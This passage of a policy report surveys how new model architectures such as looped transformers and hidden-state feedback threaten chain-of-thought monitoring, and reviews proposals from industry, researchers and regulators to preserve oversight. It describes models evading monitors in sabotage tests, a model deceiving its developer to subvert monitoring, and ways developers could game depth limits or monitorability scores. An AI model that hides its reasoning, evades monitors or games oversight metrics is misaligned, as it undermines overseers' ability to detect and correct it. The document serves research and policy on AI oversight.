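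OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The public record doesn't show who is right about the dismissals. But outsiders depend on OpenAI's staff for nearly everything they know about Astra's design, so they will learn less if employees become afraid to talk to independent testers.

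### What other companies use

Other developers have published techniques for adding serial steps, but mostly in small research models. A company's silence isn't evidence that its leading products lack these techniques, since Astra's looping became public through a leak. Rumours aren't good evidence either. One open-source project claims to reconstruct a looped design behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the design is described as speculative in the project's documentation, and Anthropic isn't involved.

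| Company | Technique | Research or product | Largest known model | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Looped transformer, according to The Information | Product | GPT-6 Astra, size undisclosed | Number of loops, which layers repeat, whether loops share a cache |
| Google DeepMind | Text diffusion with a hidden channel | Open model | DiffusionGemma, about 26 billion parameters | Whether any Gemini model uses diffusion or loops |
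| Anthropic | None disclosed | None known | None known | Whether any Claude model uses loops or hidden-state feedback |
| Meta | Hidden states fed back (Coconut) | Research with a university | GPT-2 in the original tests | Whether any product uses it |
| Microsoft | Hidden states carried alongside text | Research with universities | Full-bandwidth transformer, 1 billion parameters | Whether the gains hold in large models |
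| ByteDance | Looped transformer (Ouro), hidden-state feedback (Recycler) | Research | Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | Whether any product uses either |
| IBM | Invented symbols | Research | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | Whether symbols can replace long reasoning |
| Apple | Text diffusion with a hidden channel (CADD) | Research | Research models only | Whether any product uses it |
| Ant Group | Text diffusion | Research | LLaDA2.0, 100 billion parameters | How well monitors can follow its reasoning |
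| Nanbeige | Looped transformer with two loops | Open model | Nanbeige4.2-3B, 3 billion parameters | How looping affects its chain of thought |
| Moonshot AI | Recurrent memory (a DeltaNet variant) | Open model | Kimi-K3 | How much of its extra depth serves reasoning |

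## What developers and regulators have proposed or required

OpenAI published Astra's weak monitoring results, but it has given only a rough figure for the model's depth and has little obligation to disclose more. Researchers, an industry body and a government institute have proposed ways to make such reports routine. Some people also want companies to rule out certain architectures before they train a model.

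### Promises with conditions

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to Constantin, they also recommended creating standard tests and publishing the results, methods and limitations in system cards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published an *Issue Brief* in January 2026. The brief recommends that developers "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", all else equal, until interpretability tools give as much insight as the chain of thought does. It also advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", and suggests that a developer might forgo a slight gain in capability if it would make reasoning much less legible.

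Companies usually change a model's architecture to make it cheaper or better, so all else is rarely equal. A company could therefore build a much deeper model without breaking this norm if it thought the benefits were worth it. According to the brief, other considerations may override its recommendations.

The companies' statements are also vague. In the Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI wrote that it remained "committed to maintaining monitorability" but that there was "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts would succeed. In its safety overview for the model, the company calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research.

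*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects conditional statements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind about giving outsiders access. Anthropic would "generally seek" to tell external evaluators about an architecture if the information is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Google DeepMind may let evaluators see raw chains of thought if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. In these statements, neither company names a result that would stop it from training or releasing a model.

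### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies for regular reports, outside review and a written policy, but did not propose a maximum depth.

The reports would give the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across a company's near-frontier models. These are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. A prototype finished in December 2026 would count if it matched the best public models from June 2026, even if the company never planned to release it. Redwood includes prototypes because a company can abandon an architecture more easily at that stage, and because outside researchers would otherwise learn about it too late.

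Ideally, the figures would include the depth of the deepest near-frontier model in more than trivial use and the depth of the models staff use most. Redwood would also like companies to say whether their agents exchange hidden states, share parts of a KV cache or store memories that people can't read. Measuring depth alone can miss some of this. For example, if one agent reads part of another's cache, a lot of information may pass between them while the longest chain of steps barely grows.

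Redwood suggests no-CoT capability, meaning how well a model performs without written reasoning, as an additional or alternative measure. A company would compare how much a new architecture or training method raises a model's overall benchmark score with how much it raises the no-CoT score. For example, if the no-CoT score had historically risen by 5 points for every 10 points of overall improvement, a new architecture that raised it by 9 points for the same overall gain would stand out, even if the company kept the design secret. Testers would first have to fine-tune the model to answer directly.

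The written policy would explain which architectures the company considers risky for monitoring, what evidence would convince it that such a design is safe, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants to know how much a company is investing in these architectures, for example as a share of its research computing and staff. Those figures could reveal a change of direction years before a product appears.

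### Checking a secret design

Redwood thinks it could be enough for an outside reviewer to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without seeing the architecture.

The company would publish its method for calculating depth, including any tricks for shortening the circuit, and apply it to an open model. It would then report its own model's depth as a multiple of the open model's. Anyone could check the calculation for the open model, and the reviewer would ask the company's engineers whether they had applied the method honestly to the secret model.

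The reported number would reveal little about the design. By Redwood's rule of thumb, the invented 60-layer model in the section on calculating depth would be 5.4 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B if it ran its layers twice. A model with 120 separate layers would have the same figure, so a competitor couldn't tell which design a developer had used. This largely answers the trade-secret objection to reporting depth, but the requested details about memory and communication between agents would reveal more.

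Reviewers who verify a model's design through interviews depend on employees who know the design and feel free to talk. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, some employees may hesitate to talk, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A reviewer could ask to speak to engineers individually and choose whom to interview, but would still have less evidence than someone who could inspect the code.

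### Before or after training

A company can calculate depth before training, using only the architecture, the training recipe and the settings it plans to use. It needs a model to test before it can measure monitorability, and the result depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they push the model to evade the monitor.

The tests can also take a lot of computing. Bürger and colleagues' experiments used about 3,000 hours on A100 chips and 2,000 on the newer B200 chips, whereas Google's tool calculates depth in seconds.

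The main dispute in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is whether companies should commit to limits on architecture or to test results. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that people can't read. The opening proposal would let companies use a model internally only if the model can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried to bring out its full ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice. A company could therefore adopt neuralese if it found a way to oversee it.

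The main objection to such a test is that it comes too late. By then, many people have worked hard on the model and want to release it, so they have reason to argue that the testers pushed too hard or that a better monitor has solved the problem. Returning to the old architecture would mean repeating a very expensive training run. Sabotage tests also cover only behaviours that someone has thought of, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal behaviours no one expected.

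Even a fair test might miss the problem at first. If a new architecture made hidden reasoning improve by 50% per generation instead of 30%, the first model would be only 15% ahead of an ordinary one, but after five generations the gap would be a factor of two. By then the company might have built its software, chips and research around the new design.

The opening proposal's defender thinks it would be easier to drop an architecture once there was clear evidence against it. Such evidence would probably make a company more willing to drop the architecture, but wouldn't reduce the cost of doing so. An architecture rule can also be combined with a test. A large increase in depth could trigger extra tests on a small prototype before the company commits to the full training run. Redwood proposes something close to this, with reviews about every six months and potentially whenever a new method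 greatly increases depth.

In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay DeepMind published in September, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that a developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that its model hasn't become harder to monitor, according to Davies and Bearman's summary. Shah and Dragan support preserving transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation.

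### Evidence that outsiders can test

Redwood Research wants companies to share their monitorability results for different architectures and training methods, because its depth reports would be of limited use without evidence of what the extra depth does. It also wants companies to give outside experts the unredacted data. The experts would check the company's account, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate.

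One suggested test gives a model an ordinary task and a secret malicious one, and measures how often it completes the malicious task without a monitor detecting it. To learn how much effort evasion takes, testers would first simply tell the model to evade the monitor, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade detection.

Other tests would examine misbehaviour that the company has found in real use. This would address a weakness of many earlier experiments, in which researchers had to cause the behaviour they wanted to detect. Reviewers would look for the largest steps in the model's planning that are missing from its chain of thought. They could also train the model to hide some of these misbehaviours and check whether it then hides others.

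An auditing game is a more ambitious test. Researchers train a model to have an undesirable behavior, and auditors have to find out what the behavior is, why the model does it, in which situations, and what training caused it. The game tests a broader kind of oversight than monitoring, because a monitor could flag a bad action without answering any of these questions.

Davies and Bearman report that several developers have already given METR such access, sharing internal models and raw chains of thought for its first assessment of frontier risks in early 2026. But access isn't enough if reviewers have too little time or data. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

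### Broader lists of indicators

Davies and Bearman, who wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want companies to disclose more than depth. Their November 2026 report lists five conditions for monitoring to work, each with something to disclose:

- Qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant parts of the architecture, so that they can judge whether the model needs its written reasoning.
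- A person can follow the text. Companies would report a legibility score from 0 to 4, like the one from Emmons and colleagues.
- The text reflects the model's computation, according to several kinds of faithfulness test.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour. Companies would report how much gets past it.
- Reading the chain of thought helps. Companies would compare monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both.

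Davies and Bearman chose these from 21 candidates by scoring each out of 25 across five criteria. Access to chains of thought got 22 points. Details of the architecture got 17, with only 2 out of 5 for how likely companies are to agree, but they included them because they thought that, since Astra, the mere presence of a chain of thought could give false confidence. The scores are their own judgements, checked with about ten other researchers, so small differences mean little.

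They then compared the list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. All three got full marks for comparing monitors with and without access to the reasoning, and partial marks for everything else. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, Google DeepMind disclosed that the model was "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting everything is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. Their table only partly supports this, because partial marks often mean that a company covered a single subject or published a summary instead of the data.

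Davies and Bearman would let the companies choose their own tests, partly so that nobody can train a model for one known benchmark. But they also complain that the companies' different tests make results hard to compare. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by running the same secret tests on every company's models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) looks at oversight more widely. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, it concludes that current oversight will probably erode unless developers act, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. In his summary, Taylor recommends keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and saving enough logs to reproduce an incident. Logs are especially important for hidden memories that outlast a conversation.

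UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning at all, and about whether watching a model's actions could prevent enough harm on its own. The answer to the second question affects how much a company should be willing to give up to keep the chain of thought.

| Proposal | Architecture | Outside checks |
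|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal | Companies publish their own test results |
| Taylor and colleagues | Keep reasoning and memory in text where possible | Companies track and report changes |
| Redwood Research | Report depth and publish a policy | Third parties verify depth and review the evidence |
| Davies and Bearman | Give qualified outsiders the relevant details | Third parties read raw chains of thought |
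| Sabotage test from *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* | Any design, if monitors still catch sabotage | Companies at first, possibly governments later |

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring such reports. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. According to Constantin, the report must cover evaluations, safety measures and external evaluators' findings. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

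Those samples may reveal little about a model that reasons in hidden states, because the reasoning appears in neither the input nor the output. The Code's safety chapter also calls for a high-level description of the architecture, which could plausibly mention loops or hidden-state feedback. The chapter gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but doesn't require developers to preserve that transparency or limit depth.

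California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, so a company planning a much deeper model might have to consider monitoring, but it would largely decide for itself how to do so. The law doesn't mention chains of thought or tell developers which architectures to use.

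The same law requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Astra's evasion of monitors on OpenAI's instructions would presumably not count. The requirement also misses any real deception that the company doesn't detect.

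Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September to ask what the company had done to find out whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and record-keeping. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, citing a New York Times report that investigators received data for only one week. The letter only requests answers and places no limits on architecture. Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make independent auditing mandatory.

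### Gaming a depth limit

If a law or agreement set a maximum depth, companies would have a reason to design models that stay just below it on paper. This would be easy with a looped model, because its depth depends on the number of loops. A company could train a model to use eight loops, deploy it with two and report the lower figure, then raise the number later. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure, but says the highest depth at which the model could easily run and perform well would also be informative. Reporting both would show that the model could run with more loops than the company was using.

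A low limit could also penalise harmless designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes mostly from tiny loops with no learned parameters, while a shallower model might have a very capable hidden channel between agents. These problems matter most near the limit and much less for a rule against hidden-state feedback over hundreds or thousands of tokens, which increases depth far more.

One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* says that chains of thought that gradually turn into gibberish are difficult to define in a rule, but that architectures whose hidden chain keeps growing as they generate text have a precise mathematical definition. The participant sees only about a 25% chance that such architectures become a problem, but thinks they could quickly become very dangerous. A ban on only these architectures would probably be easier to write and enforce than a general duty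 to keep reasoning readable.

Monitorability scores can be gamed too. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on their test by listing every attribute in a patient's record as influential. No one could then tell from the score which attributes had mattered. A company under pressure to improve its published scores might unintentionally train a model to do this.

### Costs and competitors

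*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the cost of keeping a model monitorable compared with the benefit to society. Voluntary agreements may be enough if the tax is low, but if it is high, each company will worry about losing to competitors that don't keep their models monitorable, and governments may have to step in with domestic rules or international agreements.

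The published evidence suggests that developers would lose a moderate amount of efficiency by avoiding loops. The most careful comparison found that loops saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute, far less than the 50% to 90% that Kahn reported. Hidden-state feedback has so far produced small gains in small models. Either technique could help much more at scale, and companies may have unpublished results. Kahn adds that companies have another incentive to use these techniques, because competitors find it harder to copy a model whose reasoning they can't read. But companies can already protect themselves by showing customers only summaries of the reasoning.

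If the tax is still low, an agreement would be easier to reach now than after several companies have built products around hidden reasoning. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". *Astra is hard to monitor* calls for avoiding a race to the bottom "via rules if necessary".

An agreement among US companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Davies and Bearman limit their argument about coordination to US developers, but China's ByteDance has published research on both loops and hidden-state feedback. Outsiders can calculate the depth of any model whose weights are public without the developer's help. To check closed models abroad, governments would need the kind of verification that Delaney and colleagues want them to start preparing.

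OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability had declined, faced strong criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not protect monitorability, though the disclosure did give critics and legislators something specific to ask about.

### Is the chain of thought too fragile for policy?

Some evidence suggests that chains of thought would become harder to monitor even with a rule on serial depth. OpenAI says architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if the decline comes only from growing capability, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to last another year without active improvement.

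This is a good reason not to let a safety case or a permanent law depend on the chain of thought alone, but a weaker reason to ignore architecture. If other causes are already reducing monitorability, a large increase in hidden depth could speed up the loss and make it harder to reverse. Even a temporary delay would give researchers more time to learn to read hidden states. A rule could expire once they succeed, as the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation would.

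Delaney and colleagues recommend preparing for failure by developing ways to monitor and control new architectures. Taylor suggests that developers state which properties of a model their safety claims depend on and forecast how long those properties will last. A company that relies on a model's readable reasoning to justify releasing it would then have to say what it would do if the next model's reasoning were no longer readable.
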